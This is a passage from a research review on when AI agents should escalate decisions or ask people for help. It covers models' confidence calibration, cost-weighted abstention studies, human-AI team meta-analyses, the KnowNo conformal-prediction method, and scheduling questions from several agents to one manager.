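By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 4 Maverick and both Mistral models were overconfident in 75% to 92% of their conditions, while GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were underconfident in most of theirs. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, but their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

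The method assumes that removing the statistic changes only the model's confidence. But a sentence that implies a 15% error rate may also remind the model that errors are possible. If the model escalates less without that reminder, the method would count the difference as overconfidence.

GPT-5-mini appears well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points in one group of loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 points in one group of Wikipedia comments. Given its threshold of 53%, it would escalate half of those loan cases even if it were right 91% of the time. On the comments, its actual accuracy would have to fall to 26%, well below the 50% expected from a coin flip, before it escalated half of them. An operator would therefore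 get needless loan reviews and unreviewed moderation errors.

Overconfidence also has no simple relationship to caution. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, the highest of any model tested, yet it had one of the two highest thresholds. Correcting a model's confidence would therefore not be enough to make it escalate at the right time.

### Telling the model what an error costs

In the next test, the prompt told the model that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju therefore counted a choice as correct if the model escalated when the accuracy for that type of case was below 75% or acted when it was above. They also varied how much the model reasoned before it replied. The table shows the share of correct choices.

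| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy statistic only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first row is not a fair test of either model, because a model can't apply a cost ratio it hasn't been given. In the second row, Qwen3.5-9B had both numbers it needed but barely improved. It did much better only when it also reasoned at length. GPT-5-mini improved with either the numbers or longer reasoning, perhaps because its lowest setting still allows some reasoning. The two columns aren't fully comparable, since GPT-5-mini did not do the film task.

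Even with both changes, Qwen made the wrong choice in about a fifth of cases and GPT-5-mini in about an eighth. Some of these choices may have been sensible, because the statistic describes a whole group, such as everyone with a credit score above 700, while the model is also given the applicant's debts and employment. If an applicant has a high credit score but very large debts, a model might reasonably escalate, and the scoring would count that as a mistake. The study therefore measures how closely the models follow the group's rule, which may differ from the lowest-cost policy.

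### When the model has to estimate its own accuracy

Stating the penalty for an error helps less when the prompt doesn't include an accuracy figure. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline difficult exam questions. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. But the models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

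The models included GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick, which had escalated readily in the loan and booking tests. In those tests, the models received an accuracy figure, made the decision in a separate turn and could pass the case to a person. An implicit threshold therefore depends on both the model and the procedure. An operator should measure it with the prompt and escalation option that the agent will use.

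Instructions to follow a specific threshold have more effect on some models, but the threshold a model follows can be far from the one in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to ask an all-knowing helper whenever its confidence was below a given level. It asked more often as that level rose, but when it was 80% confident, it asked half the time at a stated threshold of only 46%. Gemma 3 27B hardly ever asked under the same prompt until the stated threshold reached 80%. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases the researchers then tried, it asked on more than 80% of questions when the stated threshold was 100%.

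A model that declines often can also appear to be taking the cost of an error into account when it is not. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed that tests of language models state in the prompt how confident a model should be before it answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) later tested this idea on four leading models, which declined more questions as the required confidence rose. But when it was 75% or 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

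*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the same rule on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon supplied the probability that their answer was right, much like Qwen3.5-9B without extended reasoning.

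Difficulty with arithmetic is probably not the main reason models answer when they should decline. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 under a rule where a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, which made answering pointless. The models declined only 6% to 42% of difficult science questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a plain gamble under the same rule, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time.

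They then split the work into separate calls for answering, estimating confidence and weighing the risk of answering. When a wrong answer lost eight times what a right one earned, this raised the average score on the science questions from −3.5 to −1.3, still below the 0 that a model would score by declining every question. Asking for the same three steps in a single reply brought almost no improvement. When the penalty for errors was small, splitting the work lowered scores slightly because the models declined questions they should have tried.

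Other evidence suggests that poor estimates are more to blame. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but the estimates were too high, so they tended to accept too many contracts. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many even after repeated failures and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half and earned more, mainly because it became more cautious. It did not get better at telling which contracts it could complete.

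These results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, because the penalty for failure never changed in the contract test. A model that always uses the same threshold can look rational at one penalty and do badly when the penalty rises. Barkan and colleagues also allowed for each model's attitude to risk, which makes its choices more likely to count as rational.

### Training a model to apply the formula

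DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation. Each example gets the error rate from the accuracy in the statistic and multiplies it by how many times worse an error is than an escalation. If the result is above 1, the model should escalate. With an accuracy of 91% and an error ten times as bad as an escalation, the result is 0.09 × 10 = 0.9, so the model should act. If an error is twenty times as bad, the result is 1.8, so the model should escalate.

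After training on the hotel, loan and Wikipedia tasks, the model made the correct choice in 100% of cases, apart from a borderline case where acting and escalating cost the same. It also scored 100% on the film task, which it wasn't trained on, so it had learned a procedure that works across subjects. The test used the same six cost ratios as the training, so it doesn't show how the model handles other ratios, although the written calculation should work for any ratio.

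Without the statistic, the model's score fell to about 84% on the hotel and loan tasks. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but used a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates how well the model did. If the made-up accuracy is always between 75% and 85%, the cost ratio alone nearly always determines the choice. When an error is twice as bad as an escalation, the threshold for acting is 50%, so the model acts. When an error is eight or more times as bad, the threshold is at least 87.5%, so it escalates. Both choices are usually correct, whatever the case. At a ratio of four, the model has to distinguish cases above and below 75% accuracy, and it scored only 48% to 68%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

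The training taught the model to apply a formula to an accuracy figure, not to estimate its own accuracy. An operator who has the accuracy figure and the cost of an error could get the same decisions from one line of ordinary code.

Moon tried the harder task of training a model to answer only when its chance of being right meets a stated threshold. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of trivia questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Another version, trained on four thresholds, did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But at 75% it still did no better than declining every question, and when it was also asked to keep replies to a few words, it answered 93% of them. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which did better than declining every question at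 a threshold it had not seen in training, although this was a single training run.

Ordinary code can also apply the threshold to a model's own stated confidence. When Wang and colleagues did this on the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, all ten models scored higher. GPT-5-nano went from −0.69 to almost exactly 0, the score for declining everything. But none of the ten got above 0, because the code can't correct inflated confidence. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, reported an average confidence of 91%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points.

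An operator can correct such estimates using past cases with known answers, but only if those cases resemble the new ones. Moon adjusted models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another. At a threshold of 75%, the models did worse than if they had declined every question. A lender with years of decisions on file is in a better position, because it can calculate how often the agent's predictions match those decisions for each type of applicant, and recalculate when the applicants change.

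## Help from real people

The cost calculation for loans and bookings assumed that the person who receives an escalated case is always right. Most of the earlier experiments made a similar assumption, because the helper was a script or a second language model with access to the answer. Real people misread cases, reject good answers and accept bad ones, so asking them often helps less and sometimes makes results worse.

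### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The effect size in the table, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation of individual results. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

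| People and AI together, compared with | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
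| The better of the two, when the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant.

Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show why it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If the person's and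 the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. In that case, when at least one of them had the right answer, people chose it almost every time for birds but much less often for reviews.

These results don't transfer directly to agents that ask for help. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input first and a person made the final decision. This resembles an agent that hands a decision to a person along with its own answer, but not one that asks for a fact and then decides itself. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the effect is positive or negative. A person who does worse than the AI on average may also do better on the cases where an agent with a good policy would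 ask for help.

#### Later evidence

The losses also appear in research on generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, so the losses might have been limited to older AI. But in October 2026 the same team published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the first analysis. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect of +0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two, with an effect of −0.35.

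AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. The main result is more credible because it agrees with the first analysis, which people did by hand. It also fits the earlier pattern, since better models outperform people on more tasks. In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is encouraging for agents that ask specific questions, but the studies that divided the task may also have differed in other ways.

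People in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that participants were given the correct answers as they went along in only 10. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases without practice. Where participants saw the AI's explanations but never learned the outcome, the average effect was −0.31. Where they got both explanations and outcomes, it was +0.30, though this estimate comes from 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so feedback may not have caused the difference. An agent's regular users find out over time how some of its work turns out, and they may become better helpers than participants in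 a half-hour study.

### When a person disagrees with the AI

A person's help can change an agent's answer only when the two disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of handling such disagreements in ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions about skin cancer, colonoscopies, fake videos, reviews and other matters. In the first, a person saw the AI's advice and made the final decision. In the second, a person and the AI judged the case separately, and if they disagreed, a second person who didn't see the AI's answer broke the tie. The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

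On average, people's first judgment conflicted with a correct AI answer in 21 of every 100 cases and with a wrong one in 13. After seeing the AI's advice, they mostly kept their own answer. They switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the 21 cases where it was correct, so they rejected about 14 right answers. They resisted the AI's answer in 80% of the 13 cases where it was wrong, and so kept about 10 right answers. Across these 34 cases, they ended up with about 17 or 18 right answers, compared with 21 for the AI.

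The tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer in 29% of the cases where it was right and 47% of those where it was wrong. Per 100 cases, this made about 6 right answers wrong and corrected about 6 wrong ones, so on average the procedure was about as accurate as the AI alone, though both procedures beat the AI in some datasets. It needed one person for every case and a second for about a third of them. The researchers assembled the pairs of people from recorded decisions, so nobody actually worked as a tiebreaker.

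The changes repaired answers as often as they damaged them, so if SOS counts every changed answer as a success, half of those successes would be changes that made the answer worse. Operators who use human reviewers should therefore check a sample of the changed answers against the eventual outcome.

The choice of person also matters a lot. Among people who were relatively inaccurate alone, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points when the tiebreaker was a high performer, but did 1 point worse when it was another low performer. An agent that can consult several people should send the few disputed cases to the best of them. Where nobody is good at the task, human tiebreakers add mostly noise. In one dataset, people were right about deceptive hotel reviews only 51% of the time, and the procedure did worse than AI advice that came with some kinds of explanation.

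In all these cases, a person judges the same evidence as the AI. A user who tells an agent which of two bowls to heat is in a different position, because the answer depends on what the user wants. People can answer such questions carelessly, but they don't need to be better than the agent at anything to answer them.

### People who misjudge what they know

Asking people how sure they are doesn't reliably identify the good answers. *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (2024) describes work by Fügener and colleagues (2022) on having a person or an AI pass a task to the other when unsure. This requires both to know the limits of their own knowledge, and people often did not. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarizes the result as AI delegating efficiently to people, but people delegating poorly to AI.

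This seems to favor letting the agent decide when to ask. But Kaddour and colleagues found that language-model agents can be badly overconfident too. An agent also has to estimate how good the person is, and if it relies on the person's self-assessment, its estimate will include that person's errors. A record of how often each person's past answers were right is safer, at least for questions where someone eventually learns the truth.

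An agent that shares wrong advice before asking for a person's judgment can also make that judgment worse. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites research by Jussupow and colleagues in which both novice physicians and experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses with incorrect AI advice than with no advice. It also cites work by Abdel-Karim and colleagues in which physicians thought less critically when an AI system agreed with them. An agent that needs an independent check should therefore ask for the person's judgment before showing its own.

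### People who check an agent's plan

People often fail to notice errors in an agent's plan even when they can correct them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 participants recruited online. An agent running on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and carried it out in a simulated environment. One group of participants could edit the plan, a second could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

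| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
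| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Full involvement raised the average by only two points, which was not significant, and participants found the work more demanding. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them. Editing the plan could fix this, but nearly nine in ten participants who could edit it still ended with a wrong result. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct and people's edits made the results significantly worse.

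Checking the agent's actions helped most with the trip, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. But more than three quarters of the participants who checked them still ended with a wrong result.

Misplaced trust explains much of this. In the groups that could not edit the plans, participants trusted the three flawed plans 79% to 97% of the time. The plans looked plausible, and nothing in them pointed to the error. Asking a user to approve a plan therefore gives an agent little evidence that the plan is right. A specific question, such as whether the user wants one exchange or two, would direct the user's attention to the part in doubt, but the agent would first have to notice that the part was doubtful.

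He and colleagues conclude that the form of involvement should depend on the task and the user. In their results, this could have gained at most six points over leaving the agent alone. Picking the best of the four arrangements for each task in hindsight gives an average of 60%, and some of that gain is luck.

### Agents that decide when to call a person

The participants in that study had the same chance to intervene in every task. An earlier system, ReHAC, learned when to bring a person in. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, used it on HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps of searching and reasoning. Before each step, a policy built on the open model Llama 2 chose whether ChatGPT or a person would take it. The policy's reward was the quality of the final answer minus a penalty of 0.06, 0.08 or 0.10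 for each action by a person.

In tests with real people, ReHAC earned a higher reward than people alone, ChatGPT alone, a random choice at each step, or an agent that followed a prompt about when to ask. ReHAC also gave people a smaller share of the actions as the penalty for each human action rose, from 78% at the lowest penalty to 45% at the middle one and 25% at the highest. The agent with the prompt gave people 47% at all three. People working alone incurred the penalty on every action, so their lower reward doesn't mean that their answers were worse.

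In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) went further and let an agent call people through the same kind of interface it uses to call software. Each person's entry lists their abilities, the information they have and the decisions that need their approval. The agent divides the work into parts and calls the person when a part needs their abilities, information or approval. When planning a trip, it might ask the traveler whether they would pay more for a better hotel, while keeping track of the budget and flight numbers itself.

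The study had 32 participants. Half planned trips and half outlined stories. Each did one task with Human Tool and a similar one with an ordinary assistant, where the person led the work and called on the AI as needed. Both systems used GPT-4o. Travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy with Human Tool and 72.7% with the ordinary assistant. A language model scored the stories 68.4 with Human Tool and 58.6 with the ordinary assistant, and 20 human raters also preferred the Human Tool versions. Participants reported about 20% less mental effort with Human Tool on the stories, but the reduction for travel was not statistically significant.

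The comparison shows that these participants did better when the agent led, but it doesn't show how much their answers contributed. It included no plans made by the agent alone, so the agent might have scored just as well without asking anyone. Human Tool also guided people step by step and encouraged them, which could account for some of the improvement. The agent's profile of each person came from a questionnaire in which participants rated themselves, and people often rate themselves inaccurately. This may not matter much in a 15-minute session, but an agent that uses such profiles for months should correct them based on how the person's answers turn out.

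### What simulated users get wrong

ReHAC also gives some evidence for simulated helpers. Feng and colleagues trained one version of the policy on records of GPT-4 in the person's role and another on records of real people. When they tested both with real people, the version trained on GPT-4 earned more at two of the three penalties. They suggest that GPT-4 behaves more consistently than a group of people, which makes its behavior easier to learn.

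Tests with simulated users can overstate how well an agent works with real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models in that role. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers, which gave complete information at the start and seldom expressed real uncertainty. After the agent made an error, they tended to change course without comment, while people were more likely to push back. On a 100-point index of similarity to real customers, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

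Testing a support policy on simulated customers can make questions look less necessary than they are, because a customer who volunteers everything at once leaves the agent less to ask. It can also make each answer look more useful than it would be in practice. In the planning study with Ask2Decide, real operators left out the crucial fact far more often than an uncalibrated simulated operator did. An agent working with real people may therefore need to ask more often and get less from each question.

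Simulation errors also vary with the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 retail tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose tasks so that the agent's average success rate with a simulated customer would be 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%, but the differences were larger when tasks were grouped by difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never completed with the simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time. Part of this is probably chance, because each task's difficulty was based on five simulated runs.

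Among American participants, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. A policy tuned on one simulated user could therefore ask people in some groups too few questions, even if its average looks fine. The choice of simulator also affects the results. Across all 115 retail tasks, switching only the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

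### KnowNo and guarantees that depend on a person

A statistical guarantee can also depend on the helper. KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built for household and tabletop robots, is an early example. Someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo handles the request in four steps:

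1. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not on the list.
2. The model rates each option with the probability it would give that option in a multiple-choice question.
3. The program keeps every option whose rating reaches a cut-off. The options that remain are the prediction set.
4. If one option remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it asks the person to choose among them.

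Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both remain, so the robot asks. If the plastic bowl gets 0.90, only that option remains, so the robot goes ahead.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, which uses past examples to find how low the right option's rating tends to be. Ren and colleagues collected 400 situations and labeled the right action in each, which took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. For a target of 85%, the basic method sets the cut-off at the rating that the right option reached in 341 of the 400 situations (401 × 0.85, rounded up). If a new situation comes from the same source as the examples, the right option will be in the prediction set at least 85% of the time. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter cut-off to allow for an unlucky set of examples.

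KnowNo works even if the model's ratings aren't calibrated, but poor ratings lead to larger prediction sets and more questions. With GPT-3.5 in place of Google's PaLM 2, it still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. Its guarantee requires new situations to resemble the old ones, while SOS has no such requirement. KnowNo limits how often the robot chooses a wrong action, whereas SOS limits how often an agent misses useful help.

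The table shows the 2023 results on real robots. The comparison method adds options from highest-rated to lowest until their combined rating passes a threshold. Ren and colleagues adjusted this threshold so that the method would choose the right plan as often as KnowNo.

| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
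| | Comparison method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Comparison method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo reached its targets for choosing a plan, with fewer questions than the comparison method. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes chose a correct plan but failed to carry it out, and the guarantee doesn't cover carrying out plans. The robots also often needed help, including in 92% of the sorting trials.

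The guarantee assumes that the person always picks the right option when it is in the set, and stops the robot when it isn't. Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work. Their kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of cases. If the person chose wrongly in a tenth of those, the share of right plans could fall from 87% to as low as about 80%, below the target of 85%.

A stricter cut-off might not fix this. It keeps the right option in the set more often, but it also makes the robot ask about cases it would have handled correctly alone, and each extra question is another chance for human error. The assumption that people will stop the robot is also doubtful. Participants in the plan-checking study trusted most of the flawed plans they saw, so a person who sees two reasonable but wrong options may well pick one. To get a guarantee for the whole system, an operator would have to collect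 the 400 examples with real people answering the robot's questions, and count their mistakes as failures.

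## Several agents sharing one person's attention

In the experiments so far, each agent had its helper to itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study what changes when several agents share one person. In one of their examples, a developer has two coding agents. The first is writing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone to use for the start and end of the day. The second is building a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Whichever question the developer answers first, the other agent has to wait.

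Most people don't yet run several agents at once. In one week of June 2026, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at the same time, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). Among OpenAI's own staff, 28.6% ran five or more at once that week. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents, eight of whom usually ran three. The developers sometimes found that an agent had been waiting on a question they had missed.

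Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. That doesn't necessarily mean people should answer faster. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that the company's study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

### The model

In Wang and colleagues' main example, a procurement manager has several agents, each handling one purchase. Each agent does not know one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. Records of earlier orders may contain it, or only the manager may know it.

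In each time period, an agent can search the records, wait, or do a unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, such as adding up each supplier's price and shipping. It can also send the manager a question, which stays open while the agent continues to work or search. If a search then finds the fact, the agent withdraws the question. In each period, the manager is available with a fixed probability and answers at most one question.

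A central program makes all the decisions and tries to minimize the expected total of four costs:

- **Delay:** every unfinished task adds a cost in each period, and urgent tasks add more.
- **Search:** each search uses computing time and tools.
- **Interruption:** each question adds a cost when the agent sends it, even if the agent later withdraws it.
- **Answering:** each answer takes some of the manager's time.

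An idle agent adds no cost of its own, which fits Hochstein's point. Only late tasks do.

Unlike in most of the earlier cases, an agent here can't act on a guess and risk an error, because no task can finish without the missing fact. The model therefore covers where an agent should get the fact and when it should ask, not whether it needs help.

### When to stop searching and ask

Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact at all. Let p be the chance that they do, α the chance that one search finds the fact if it is there, and k the number of failed searches so far. The chance that the next search succeeds is

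p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k).

Suppose p is 60% and α is 50%. In 100 such tasks, the records contain the fact in 60, and the first search finds it in 30, so its chance of success is 30%. The records contain the fact in only 30 of the remaining 70 tasks. The second search finds it in 15 of those, so its chance of success is 15/70, or 21%. The third finds it in 7.5 of the remaining 55, or 14%.

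Wang and colleagues prove that when an agent has no other work left, its best policy depends on two thresholds, each a number of failed searches. One determines when the agent sends its question, and the other determines when it stops searching if the question is still unanswered.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for each period of delay, 1 for an answer, and 0.1 for a search, and the manager is available half the time. When the question is already open and the manager is away, a successful search avoids the answer and an average wait of two periods, a total penalty of 3. Another search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.1/3, or 3.3%. The fifth search has a 4.3% chance and the sixth a 2.2% chance, so the agent should stop after five failures.

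If a search succeeds before the agent has asked, the agent also avoids interrupting the person. It should therefore search longer before asking when the penalty for an interruption is higher. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. It should ask after one failed search if the penalty is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

### Why other work is a reason to ask sooner

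Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer. Searching for the answer would take time away from the other work.

In their example, a single search shows whether the records contain the fact, there is a 50% chance that they do, and an interruption costs 1. The other costs are the same as before. The table shows the expected total cost, calculated from their formulas.

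| | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

When there is no other work to do, searching first adds 1 for the period and 0.1 for the search. Half the time the search fails, which adds 1 for the interruption, 1 for the answer and 2 for the average wait. The total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1. Asking at once adds 1 for the interruption and 1 for the period. If the manager is available, the answer adds 1. If not, the agent searches, which adds 0.1, and half the time it has to wait for an answer, which adds 3. The total is 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 3.3.

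An agent can do a unit of other work while it waits for the manager, so the work adds a period of delay only if a search finds the fact. An agent that searches first finds the fact half the time, so the work adds 0.5 periods to its expected delay. An agent that asks at once finds the fact by searching only a quarter of the time, so the work adds 0.25 periods, which now makes asking at once slightly better.

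Asking at once saves only 0.05, and it raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%. If the penalty for an interruption were 1.1 instead of 1, the two options would tie. But the increase in answers is common. When Wang and colleagues let a single agent search repeatedly, adding a unit of other work raised the expected number of answers under the best policy in at least 88% of the settings they tried. This reason for asking early is separate from the one in the coding tests, where an agent had to redo work if the answer came late.

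### Withdrawing a question

Asking at once is better in this example only because the agent can withdraw its question. If sending the question ended the search, asking at once would mean a loss of 4 (1 for the interruption, 1 for the answer and 2 for the wait). Searching first would mean a loss of 3.60, so the agent should search first.

Letting the agent withdraw questions therefore lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, but the manager answers more often even though the agent cancels some questions. With repeated searches, withdrawal lowered the cost in all the single-task settings tested, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average. It also raised the expected number of answers in 19% to 40% of the settings.

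A low support rate therefore does not always mean that a policy is good. SOS is designed to make as few calls for support as its target allows and gives no credit for finishing sooner, so the additional answers would count only as a loss.

### Why ranking the agents one by one can fail

A simple way to order the questions waiting for a manager is to score each one based on its own task, using factors such as the task's urgency and the chance that a search will succeed. The manager then answers the question with the highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score always gives the best order.

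In their example, the manager is always available but answers only one question per period. The agents have no other work, and one search shows whether the records contain the fact a task needs. Searches, interruptions and answers cost very little. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its fact. Task B has a delay cost of 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance of finding its fact. The table shows the expected total cost for these two tasks alone and with a third, Task C, which has a delay cost of 0.5 per period and needs a fact that only the manager knows.

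| Manager answers first | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| B | 6.135 | 7.360 |

With two tasks, the manager should answer A while B searches. B's search will probably fail, but B then has to wait only one more period, a penalty of 1. With three tasks, answering A first will probably leave both B and C waiting. If the manager answers B first while A searches, A has a 75% chance of finding the fact it needs, and the manager can then turn to C.

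If each task's score depends only on that task, adding C can't change the order of A and B, so their order will be wrong either before or after C joins. But in 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third reversed the correct order of the other two in only 2.0%, and changed which question the manager should answer first in only 0.8%. A good ranking would therefore usually pick the right question. Coordination matters more for deciding how much each agent should search before asking the manager.

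### A price for each pair of tasks

A computer can work out the best policy exactly for three or four tasks, but the number of possible situations multiplies with each additional task. Wang and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which needs exact solutions only for single tasks and pairs:

1. For each task, the program calculates the lowest expected cost if that task had the manager to itself.
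2. For each pair, it calculates the lowest expected cost if the two tasks shared the manager. The amount by which this exceeds the two separate costs is the price of sharing.
3. It estimates the future cost of any situation by adding up the costs of the single tasks and the prices of all the pairs.
4. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

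Suppose the manager is available half the time and two agents cannot continue without an answer. Each period of delay causes a loss of 4 for the first agent and 1 for the second. The manager should answer the first agent first, so the second waits an extra two periods on average. Sharing the manager therefore adds an average loss of 2 × 1 = 2.

The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack their fact. In the example with A, B and C, answering any question leaves only two such tasks, so the policy correctly chooses B. Once no search can succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice the lowest possible.

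Checking agents only in pairs can miss a bottleneck. Suppose the manager is always available and can answer one question per period, and 12 agents each have nine periods of other work. The manager can answer any two agents in time, but not all 12. Because the policy looks at pairs, every price is zero at first, and answering a question now looks as good as answering it later. A version of the policy that postpones questions when options tie would reach a total cost of 163, when the lowest possible is 114. The recommended version avoids this problem by answering a question when options tie.

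### Results on simulated tasks

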